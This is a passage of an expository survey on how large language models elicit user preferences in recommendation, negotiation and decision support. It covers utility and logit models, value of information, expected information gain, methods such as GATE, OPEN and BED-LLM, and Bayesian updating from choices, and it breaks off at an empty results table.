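# Large language models as preference elicitors in recommendation, negotiation and decision support

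## What preference elicitation is and why one request is not enough

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, showing options or observing choices. Decision analysts, economists and designers of recommender systems worked on it long before language models existed, mostly with interviews, forms and purchase records. Large language models now do some of this work in ordinary conversation.

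Large language models elicit preferences in recommendation, negotiation and decision support. An assistant books a flight to New York for someone who has named the city and little else. Before answering the first offer, an agent selling a bicycle for its owner must know what the owner would accept. A decision-support tool helps a patient choose between an operation and long-term medication, and the right choice depends on how that patient weighs a few bad weeks against years of side effects. A program can look up the timetable, the going rate for bicycles and the medical evidence, but not what the traveller, the owner and the patient care about.

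In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees in four parallel versions of an office market. Claude interviewed each principal (the person on whose behalf an agent negotiates) for less than ten minutes, and the agents then bargained without consulting the principals again. The same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was selling and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Both agents worked from the same interview, so the gap came from the bargaining. But whether $38 was acceptable depended on the owner, and the interview was the only chance to find out.

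### What a first request leaves out

A latent preference is an unstated preference that affects how satisfied the user will be. A request is underspecified when several options satisfy its wording equally well but the user would not value them equally. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) formalizes this by pairing each request with a set of candidate actions. Several of these actions may be correct, and the preferred action is the correct one that also fits the user's latent preferences.

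In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They kept the conversations in which the user reworded the query after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference, such as a criterion for comparing things. Because the study had only three participants and kept only conversations with reworded queries, its figures are better evidence of what people leave out than of how often they do so. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment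 that comes closer to measuring how often, in which paid annotators tried to convey fully specified instructions through a chat window and conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

One reason is that people omit what seems obvious. Yang, Shi and colleagues observe in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) that developers expect a model to fill the gaps in a prompt with common sense, with some reason. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini on requirements that the prompt did not mention, and in 41.1% of cases the models met the requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under some condition, such as a warning about the weather at a destination. The guesses were also unstable. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. Stating every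 requirement did not solve the problem, because the models' performance could fall by 19% as the list grew.

Stronger models will guess more of these requirements correctly, but that test covered requirements that annotators thought important for an application as a whole. Training can teach a model what most people expect of a travel plan, but it is much less help in predicting whether a particular traveller minds a stopover.

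People also cannot foresee which trade-offs will arise. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, opens with the example of a user who wants a flight to New York. The user forgot to give dates, which a question can fix. The user would accept a layover but not a higher price, and has a budget that turns out to exclude every flight on sale. The user realises that luggage matters only after seeing a fare that includes checked luggage. A more careful first message would have included the dates but not the rest, because those preferences depend on what the search turns up.

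The benchmark uses another language model to simulate the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models from 2024 and 2025, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. In the shopping tasks, with ordinary prompting, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on firm preferences that the user had not mentioned and 0.23 on preferences that only new information could bring out. The simulated user had instructions to reveal the second kind only if the agent brought up the relevant feature. Most human shoppers are more forthcoming, so the low score partly reflects the benchmark's design.

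People also change their minds. Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems*, cite a study of a voice-controlled film recommender in which about 41% of users tried to refine their first request. Some were probably correcting the system rather than changing what they wanted. Others may have had no settled preference and formed one along the way, which researchers call preference construction. When Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, all of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature.

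### Preferences as numbers

To compare options, a program needs some representation of what the user cares about. The usual one is a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. The simplest version scores an option on several attributes, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the person cares about that attribute, and adds up the results:

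u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the option's score on one attribute and each w is the weight on that attribute. For example, two flights to New York could be scored from 0 to 1 on cheapness and directness. One has a stopover and the lowest fare, so it scores 1 and 0. The other is direct and mid-priced, so it scores 0.5 and 1. For a traveller who puts a weight of 4 on cheapness and 3 on directness, the stopover flight totals 4 and the direct flight totals 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5. For a traveller who puts the same 4 on cheapness but only 1 on directness, the stopover flight still totals 4, but the direct flight drops to 3. Both travellers could have typed the same request, and a better flight search would not distinguish them.

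Adding up the values of separate attributes assumes that the value of one does not depend on the others. This is often slightly wrong, since legroom, for example, matters more on a twelve-hour flight than on a short one. Decision analysts have formulas with extra terms for such combinations, but these require learning more numbers about each person.

People do not always choose the option with the highest score, and an observer never sees everything that matters to them. The logit choice model allows for this by turning utilities into probabilities:

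P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

P(i) is the probability of choosing option i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every option on offer. For the traveller who values directness, the direct flight's utility is higher by 1, so the probability of choosing it is exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(4)), or about 73%. With two options, a utility gap of 2 would give 88%, and no gap would give 50%. Adding 10 to every utility wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between utilities.

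Kenneth Train's textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) traces the logit formula to Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities. Marschak showed in 1960 that it is consistent with people maximising their utility, and McFadden completed the theory in 1974. Logit became the most widely used model of its kind because it is easy to compute and interpret. Its best-known weakness comes from Luce's assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If an airline has a direct flight and a stopover flight, then adds a second direct flight almost identical to the first, the model predicts that the new flight will draw the same proportion of passengers from each existing flight, which is hard to believe.

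An assistant can also use the formula to infer a user's weights from a choice. A prior is the set of probabilities that the assistant assigns to the user's possible preferences before it sees a piece of evidence. The posterior is the set it assigns afterwards, and the change is a belief update. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be either of our two travellers, and the user picks the direct flight. The traveller who values directness would pick it 73% of the time, and the other would pick it 27% of the time. The probability that the user is the first traveller therefore rises from 50% to 73%, which is a large change for one click but still leaves the assistant far from certain.

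### When a question is worth asking

First requests leave a lot out, but an assistant shouldn't ask about everything, because each question takes the user's time and patience. It should ask only when the answer is likely to help enough to justify that. Decision theory has had a way to judge when a question is worth asking since the 1960s, and a small example shows most of how it works.

A traveller asks for a hotel. The assistant thinks the traveller wants a quiet one with probability 0.6 and a central one with probability 0.4. The right hotel is worth 10 to the traveller and the wrong one is worth 2. If the assistant books without asking, its best choice is the quiet hotel, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, compared with 5.2 for the central one. If it asks and the traveller answers truthfully, it always books the right hotel, which is worth 10. Asking therefore adds 10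 − 6.8 = 3.2 on average, so it is worthwhile if the traveller values the time and effort of answering at less than 3.2.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent should ask a question only if the value of the information exceeds the utility lost by asking it. To calculate that value, the agent first finds the best action under its current beliefs and that action's expected utility. For each possible answer, it then updates its beliefs and finds the best action again, and it averages the resulting utilities by how likely each answer is. The value of information is this average minus the original expected utility. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a closely related quantity to grade agents. For each fact that only the user knows, a solver computes the loss that can follow from not knowing it, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a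 question was good. Both measures depend on the stakes, whereas expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's preferences, does not.

Small changes to the example greatly change the value of asking. If the assistant is 90% sure that the traveller wants quiet, guessing scores 9.2 on average and asking adds only 0.8. If, in the original example, the traveller's answer is misleading one time in five, asking leads to the right hotel 80% of the time, for an average of 8.4, and the value of the question halves to 1.6.

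The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the traveller can switch hotels free of charge, and that answering a question and sending a correction each reduce the total value by 1. Asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9. Booking the quiet hotel and waiting for complaints gives 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.6, because the correction is needed only 40% of the time. Booking without asking is therefore better here, though asking would be better if the booking were non-refundable.

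Finally, suppose a third hotel is both quiet and central, and worth 10 whichever the traveller wants. The assistant still doesn't know which that is, but asking is now worth nothing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models avoid such needless questions. In tasks such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting, a model had to act if one option was acceptable under every remaining possibility, ask if no option was, and propose a change to the constraints if the request was impossible. GPT-6 Astra chose the right step in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Acting was the right step in 303 of the 321 tasks it failed, and in 468 of the 551 that Claude 5 Sonnet failed.

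Much of these models' difficulty in telling a useful question from an idle one seems to come from how the prompt describes the task. On another set of tasks, each paired with a nearly identical one that called for a different step, Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.33% when the instructions spelled out what a complete response must contain.

### From the analyst's interview to open conversation

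Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which set out multi-attribute decision analysis, is the classic treatment of the weighted sum. An analyst works with the decision-maker to list the attributes, then asks questions such as how much salary a job applicant would give up for ten more days of holiday. The answers fix the weights. This makes sense for siting an airport but takes too long for booking a hotel, so recommender systems needed something shorter. In the late 1970s, as Jannach and colleagues recount, Rich envisioned a computerised librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes in natural language. Language technology was not ready, and many of the systems that followed relied on forms. Some asked questions in an order that designers had planned in advance, filling a slot for each attribute. Others used critiquing, an idea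 from 1982, in which the system shows an item early on and the user presses a button to ask for something cheaper. In either design, the system could learn only about attributes that someone had thought to include.

Language models can ask about attributes that are not on a fixed list, and they can treat a remark like "somewhere my mother won't complain about" as evidence about stairs, noise and price at once. But they don't produce the analyst's sheet of weights, which the client could read and dispute. Researchers have tried to restore some of that openness. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to write down a probability for each candidate preference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep a short list of hypotheses in plain words and have a model score how well each fits the conversation so far. They avoid using the probabilities the model assigns to words, because typos and text length can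 affect those probabilities. In both methods, the numbers are a model's estimates and are not guaranteed to change as the rules of probability require.

### The loop

Put together, these pieces make a cycle that an assistant can go through many times with the same person:

1. Start with assumptions. The prior comes from the user's history where there is any. Where there is none, a situation known as a cold start, it comes from whatever the model supposes about people in general.
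2. Ask a question or show some options, if the likely benefit exceeds the cost to the user.
3. Update the probabilities in the light of the answer or choice.
4. Act: recommend the hotel, make the offer, set out the treatments. The user's reaction is fresh evidence, so this step can lead back to the one before.
5. Remember what is likely to hold next time.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes personalised agents as a closed loop in which stored preferences shape actions and the results refine those preferences. Refining them is harder than saving a transcript. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a user who favours affordable options but has never said so. The evidence is scattered across past requests to different services, and an agent has to notice the pattern before applying it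 to a service the user has not tried.

The agents in Project Deal went through this loop only once. After the interview, they acted with no chance to check anything with their principals. When the employees met to hand over the goods, one learned that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had read his taste correctly from a few minutes of conversation, but a single message asking him to confirm would have prevented the purchase.

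## Choosing which question to ask

The simplest way to make a language model elicit preferences is to give it a description of the task and the conversation so far, then ask it for the most informative next question. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* and tested how much a model could learn about a person in five minutes.

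### Prompting the model to interview the user

The researchers compared three question formats. In one, the model made up an example for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine that the user might or might not want to read. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health. In the third, it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and what draws the user to them. In early trials, people had talked freely with the model, but it repeated itself, or followed the latest remark and lost track of the task. Holding the model to a set format mostly prevented these problems.

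Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes with one method and then labelled the test cases for one of three tasks: which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. The email task depends less on taste than on what someone believes the rules are, but it includes many odd cases that people do not think of in advance. GPT-4, which had also asked the questions, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each case. A method scored well if its transcripts led GPT-4 to give the participant's real answers a higher probability than it did without a transcript, and better still if this happened early in the five minutes.

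For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles. A program chose the articles at random for one group and drew them in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles for the other.

The researchers had registered their analyses in advance. Open questions outperformed all the alternatives on articles and emails, and did about as well as the written paragraph on stealing bread. In the email task, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In the paper's first version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) also reported that yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraph in every setting, but the groups of 19 to 31 people were too small to confirm every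 difference statistically.

Participants also rated how mentally demanding the exercise was on a scale from 1 to 7. Answering questions was no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions and labelling were the least demanding. The people who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and at 3.9 afterwards.

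Much of GATE's advantage was speed. By the end of the five minutes, the differences between methods had shrunk, and some were no longer statistically significant. The result also depended on which model made the predictions. With GPT-4o and the same transcripts, open questions kept their lead on articles but fell behind on emails. One participant had mistakenly said that an address need not contain a period after the @ sign. GPT-4o predicted that this person would reject an ordinary address with a period there, while GPT-4 did not.

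A more basic weakness of prompting is that it gives a developer little control over what the model asks next. The prompt for the article task told Mixtral, an open model that predicted people's answers about as well as GPT-4 did, to go for breadth rather than depth. But when one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about emergency shelters, food storage and disaster planning for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about the role of running in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

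### Expected information gain

A program can avoid such detours if it has a way to score questions before asking them. The usual score is expected information gain, which statisticians have used to choose experiments since Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question q is

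EIG(q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preference)

The first term measures the assistant's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the user's preference were known, averaged over the preferences the user might have. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict given the user's preference.

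Suppose a traveller wants a hotel and the assistant considers four profiles equally likely. The traveller wants somewhere quiet and cheap, quiet and luxurious, central and cheap, or central and luxurious. Here are four questions it could ask:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the profile were known | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or central? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Would a basic hostel outside town suit you? (only the quiet, cheap profile says yes) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
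| Do you like going out in the evening? (the central profiles say yes nine times in ten, the quiet ones once in ten) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| An odd or an even room number? (everyone answers at random) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first question splits the four profiles into two pairs, so either answer leaves two profiles and reduces the assistant's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. The hostel question separates one profile from the other three. A yes, which comes a quarter of the time, identifies the profile. A no leaves three profiles, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and the gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

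The question about evenings also splits the profiles evenly, but people's answers sometimes don't match their profile, so it yields less information than the hostel question, which splits the profiles unevenly. Answers to the room-number question are as unpredictable as answers to the first question, but they reveal nothing about the user's profile.

The assistant can calculate the gain from its uncertainty about answers, as in the table, or from its uncertainty about profiles, as in the hostel calculation, and both methods give the same result. The first is usually easier with a language model, because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers and the model can assign a probability to each. A profile may be a whole paragraph, and the probability a model assigns to one wording of that paragraph is a poor guide to how strongly the evidence supports the taste it describes.

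### From fixed lists to open questions

To use this score, an assistant needs a set of possible preferences and a way to predict how a person with each preference would answer. The first attempts with language models simplified one or the other.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes a method that starts with a fixed list of items. A language model proposes questions and predicts how the user would answer each one if a given item were the right one. The method then asks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about which item is right. This takes more computation than plain prompting but needs no training data for the task. It also assumes that the right item fully determines the answer to each question, so it can't account for questions whose answers an item only makes more or less likely.

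*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) introduced OPEN, a method that divided the work between GPT-4 and a separate statistical model. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether the article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. The statistical model estimated how much weight the user put on each feature. It then chose two options, each with two features, whose comparison would give the most information about those weights. GPT-4 turned the pair into a readable question with sample articles.

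About 40 people tried each version and then chose between real New York Times articles in 15 pairs. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did. It also picked better comparisons than GPT-4 picked for itself. But people who read the raw feature lists instead of GPT-4's wording were much worse at conveying their preferences.

The division of labour had a drawback, because the statistical model could not process answers in the user's own words. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons from either source, because a free-form answer can hold more information than a choice between two options. The full OPEN system still performed best, but it relied on comparisons, which leave out much of what people could tell it.

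*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL, an algorithm for large catalogues, where putting every item description into the prompt is impractical. PEBOL keeps a running estimate of what the user likes and uses it to select one item at a time. The language model then writes a question from that item's description alone. The selection rule balances items that already look promising against items the system has little information about, since the aim is to find the user's favourites rather than map all of their tastes.

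### BED-LLM step by step

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, dropped both the fixed list and the assumption that a preference settles every answer. They developed the method on the game 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. At each turn it goes through these steps:

1. Sample hypotheses. The model lists possible targets that fit the conversation so far, aiming for at least 15. It writes them as a single list, with an instruction to vary them, because separate requests keep producing the same few famous names.
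2. Discard contradictions. For each candidate, the model estimates how probable the earlier answers would be if that candidate were the target. The program drops the candidate if any of these probabilities falls below 0.2. Without this check, candidates that earlier answers have ruled out keep reappearing. The survivors all get equal weight, and those that also fit the next answer carry over to the next turn.
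3. Propose questions. The model writes 15 questions, preferably ones that divide the candidates into groups of similar size.
4. Score them. For every question and every candidate, the model puts a probability on each possible answer. These numbers supply both terms of the formula.
5. Ask the question with the highest score, record the answer and start again.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a player who knows only that the target is a man born in the twentieth century, with candidates including Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. Asking whether the man is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the candidates divide almost evenly and the facts are clear. Asking whether he is an artist scores 0.56 − 0.41 = 0.15, because the split is uneven and "artist" is open to interpretation. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01,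 because the player can't predict the answer and learning that the man was Obama wouldn't help.

In the tests, a second language model answered the questions. Each category had 100 targets, and the player never saw the list. With six models from 2024, BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and category. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, along with variants that remove or replace one part of the method. The standard errors are between 2.6 and 5 percentage points.

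| Method | What it does differently | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Answer entropy | Uses only the first term of the formula | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Even split | Assumes each candidate settles the answer, and divides the candidates evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Uncertainty about targets | Measures uncertainty over targets instead of answers | 70% | 55% | 26% |
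| Model's choice | Lets the model pick from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No filter | Keeps candidates that contradict earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Reasoning first | Has the model write out its reasoning, then ask | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Plain prompting | Asks for the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |

Removing the filter hurt performance the most. For animals and things, scoring questions against candidates that had already been ruled out worked worse than not scoring the questions at all. Performance also fell by 22 to 36 points when GPT-4o picked the proposed question it judged most informative, without a calculated score.

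Newer models reason at length before they write, and reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's score on celebrities from 45% to 63%. So part of the gap between plain prompting and BED-LLM may have closed since 2024.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

Several earlier methods, including that of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, in effect choose the question whose answer is hardest to predict. This works when the user's preference determines the answer, because the second term of the formula is then zero. In 20 Questions, this condition nearly holds for animals, and the answer-entropy variant did almost as well as the full method. It holds less well for celebrities, because many questions about them have no clear answer, and the variant trailed the full method by 22 points.

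Preferences are even further from the ideal case. Suppose an assistant is trying to learn someone's taste in films and considers asking for their favourite flavour of ice cream. The answer is very hard to predict, so a program that scores questions only by answer entropy would rate this one highly. But people who love westerns and people who love musicals presumably choose their ice cream in much the same way, so the answer doesn't help the assistant learn their taste in films. The second term of the formula is therefore as large as the first, and the two cancel. Leaving out the second term saves no computation, because both terms use the same probabilities.

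Choudhury and colleagues tested this on films. They took the ratings of 200 real users from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph about each person's taste. A language model then simulated each user based on that paragraph. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option. After every question it recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5.

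BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those from plain prompting, while choosing questions by answer entropy did no better than plain prompting. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were models from different families, which is encouraging because real users do not answer the way the questioner would. Plain prompting was more competitive here than in 20 Questions, likely in part because tastes overlap. Someone who likes slow historical dramas may also like heist films, and no question divides film lovers as cleanly as "Is it a mammal?" divides animals.

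BED-LLM also selects only one question at a time. It picks the one that would yield the most information now, even if a less informative question would lead to a better one next. Statisticians have methods for planning the whole sequence of questions, but Choudhury and colleagues did not test them with language models.

### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM leaves the language model unchanged and does extra work before every question. The alternative is to do the work once, in training. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) does this with an idea borrowed from diffusion models, which generate images. Diffusion models learn by adding noise to real images until they are unrecognisable, then practising removing it. The paper uses written profiles of users' taste in films in place of images, and missing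 information in place of noise.

In the first stage, called the forward process, the larger model Gemini 2.0 sorts the entries in a complete profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. A program then deletes the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific. For example, one profile lists favourite genres, subgenres, themes, humour and directors, and mentions a limited interest in animated musical dramas. The program deletes the entry on musicals first, then directors, then humour, and deletes genres last. Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the remaining partial profile with the question that would recover the missing entry.

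The second stage, the reverse process, trains the smaller Gemma 7B on these examples. The model learns to produce the next question from a partial profile. Because the deletions removed specific details before general ones, it learns to ask general questions first. In conversation, the trained model tended to ask about genre, era and decade first, then about directors, visual style and tone, and finally about special effects, humour and atmosphere.

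The researchers tested the model by starting from an empty profile, letting it ask a simulated user up to ten questions, and comparing the resulting profile with the true one. They used ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model did better when it could see its earlier questions along with the answers, while the untrained model did worse. Both repeated themselves less when they could see those questions, but the untrained model's new questions were poor.

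Those are large gains on a narrow measure. The true profiles had the same kinds of headings as those in the training data, so the model could improve partly by learning which headings to expect. The researchers did not test whether the recovered profiles led to better film recommendations, or whether people would find the questions sensible. The training also rewards asking questions in a particular order rather than gaining information from them, even though a user who has already said "something like *Jaws*" may not need the question about genre.

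Other methods train models more directly to ask useful questions. According to Choudhury and colleagues, some researchers reward a model for conversations that reach the right answer quickly, while others train it to prefer questions with high answer entropy. The second approach would reproduce the ice-cream problem in the trained model.

### Broad questions first

Models do not always start with general questions, though doing so seems sensible. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which GPT-4o plays a user with hidden preferences and answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant can ask one question per turn, and after each answer it writes a full response to the user's original request. A separate GPT-4o judge checks whether the response satisfies every hidden preference. The conversation ends when a response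 does, or after ten turns.

The assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models even when the benchmark appeared. They answered personal requests, summarised texts to the user's taste and played 20 Questions. Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates between 32% and 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. For individual combinations of model and topic, the rates ranged from 7% to 100%.

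The topic often mattered more than the model. With three hidden preferences, the four assistants satisfied 87% to 93% of users with medical questions but only 17% to 50% of shoppers. With a single hidden preference, GPT-4o-mini needed fewer than two questions on average for a medical user and more than six for a shopper. These results don't show that the assistants were better at interviewing patients. Unlike a question about which running shoes to buy, a medical question may have a cautious, conventional answer that satisfies many patients before the assistant has learned much about them.

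In one restaurant conversation, a user who avoids spicy food asks for places to eat in Mumbai without mentioning that preference. GPT-4o-mini asks what cuisine the user likes, then whether they want fine dining or something casual. Its third question, about dietary restrictions, reveals the preference. Qwen2.5 7B also begins with cuisine, and the user mentions authentic Indian dishes. Qwen then asks which region of India interests them, which dishes from Maharashtra they would like to try, and whether they will be visiting during a festival. It asks about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question. The conversation narrows too early because each question follows naturally from the last answer, as Mixtral's did with the post-apocalyptic fiction.

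The example also shows why the stakes matter, which expected information gain doesn't take into account. Suppose one diner in ten avoids spicy food, half prefer fine dining and half casual, and all answer truthfully. A yes-or-no question about spice then gains 0.47 bits and a question about dining style gains 1 bit, so a program that maximised expected information gain would ask about style first. But a wrong guess about style would make the evening slightly less pleasant, whereas a wrong guess about spice in Mumbai could leave the user with little to eat. A program that maximised the value of information could therefore ask about spice first.

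Choosing better questions would not fix the most common failures in the conversations about personal requests. The models uncovered a preference but then neglected it in later turns, or applied it only partly in the final answer.

The exact percentages call for some caution. GPT-4o, the judge, followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations, according to a majority vote of three Claude models. An assistant also gets up to ten attempts to satisfy the judge, and a real person asking for a restaurant would probably not allow that many.

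### How many questions people will put up with

Most of these experiments suggest that a few good questions provide much of the useful information. In the GATE study, predictions improved quickly and then levelled off within the five minutes. In the benchmark of Tsaknakis and colleagues, conversations averaged six turns or more in only a third of the settings, even though failures counted as ten turns. The trained questioner of Montazeralghaem and colleagues gathered broad information in its first five turns and moved on to details in the sixth or seventh.

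This is consistent with the arithmetic. In the hotel example, two well-chosen questions identify the traveller's profile, so a third adds nothing. Real tastes have more than four varieties, but later questions still tend to concern smaller matters. Plain prompting does not estimate how useful the next question would be, so a developer has to limit the number of questions in advance or trust the model to stop at the right time.

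It is harder to say how much a question burdens the user. Participants in the GATE experiments earned about $12 an hour and had agreed to spend five minutes answering. They could report that the questions were not mentally demanding, but unlike a shopper, who might leave after the third question, they had little reason to quit. Questions can also irritate users for reasons other than effort. In the OPEN study, participants found every method about equally demanding, yet some complained that GPT-4's open questions were repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had its own "agenda".

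Careful selection also takes time. On the full set of animals with Qwen2.5 72B, plain prompting took 26 minutes and had a 45% success rate. Letting the model pick from a list of proposed questions took 45 minutes and raised the rate to 61%, while BED-LLM took about two and a half hours and reached 95%. The list method might be good enough for a hotel booking, but for a choice someone will live with for years, BED-LLM's higher success rate is worth a few more seconds before each question.

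An assistant can also learn more from each turn by showing the user something to react to. Tsaknakis and colleagues had the assistant present a draft summary along with its question, and the simulated user could either answer the question or comment on the draft. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64–80% to 98–100%, depending on the type of text. The simulated user had exact preferences and would state them, which makes the method look better. The conversations became shorter only for patents, and reading a draft takes longer than answering a question.

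## Updating beliefs from answers and choices

A good question helps only if the assistant interprets the answer correctly. Each answer, choice, rating or comment on a draft should change the assistant's estimate of what the user wants. In simple settings, probability theory determines exactly how much it should change, so researchers can compare a language model's updates with the correct ones.

### One update, worked through

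Suppose a travel assistant has three hypotheses about a user, who may be price-minded, time-minded, or indifferent and picking at random. It gives each a probability of 1/3. It then shows three flights, and the user picks the fast, expensive one. A price-minded user would do that with probability 0.1, a time-minded user with probability 0.8 and an indifferent user with probability 1/3. These numbers are the likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them with the priors:

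P(type | choice) = P(type) × P(choice | type) / P(choice)

| Type of user | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Time-minded | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.65 |
| Indifferent | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.27 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.411, which is P(choice), the probability the assistant would have given this choice before seeing it. Dividing each product by P(choice) gives the posterior. The user is now probably time-minded, but an assistant that treated this as certain would be wrong about one time in three. The probability of the indifferent type falls only a little, because someone who picks at random will quite often pick a fast flight.

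The posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice. If the user sees a similar set of flights and again takes the fast, expensive one, the probabilities become 0.01, 0.84 and 0.15. The probabilities change less than they did the first time, but the two choices are equally strong evidence. Each multiplies the odds of time-minded over price-minded by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the odds go from even to 8 to 1 and then to 64 to 1. Reversing the order of the choices would not change the result.

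Finding the likelihoods is the hard part in practice. The logit formula can supply them, and *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses it to update a user's weights after each choice. Setting the price-minded user's likelihood at 0.1 instead of 0 is important, because a likelihood of 0 would let one uncharacteristic choice rule out that type permanently.

### The flight experiment

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make such updates without being told to. Their simulated users chose among flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gave 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all. Every user picked the flight with the highest sum of feature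 values, weighted by that user's preferences.

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights without being shown the weights, and then learned which one the user had chosen. After every round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it whether its answers were right.

With only 624 possible users, an ordinary program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers' Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely, then rules out those whose weights conflict with the user's choice. It recommends the flight that scores best under the remaining users' average weights. No assistant starting from the same assumptions could be expected to do better. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Random guessing would score 33%.

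| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
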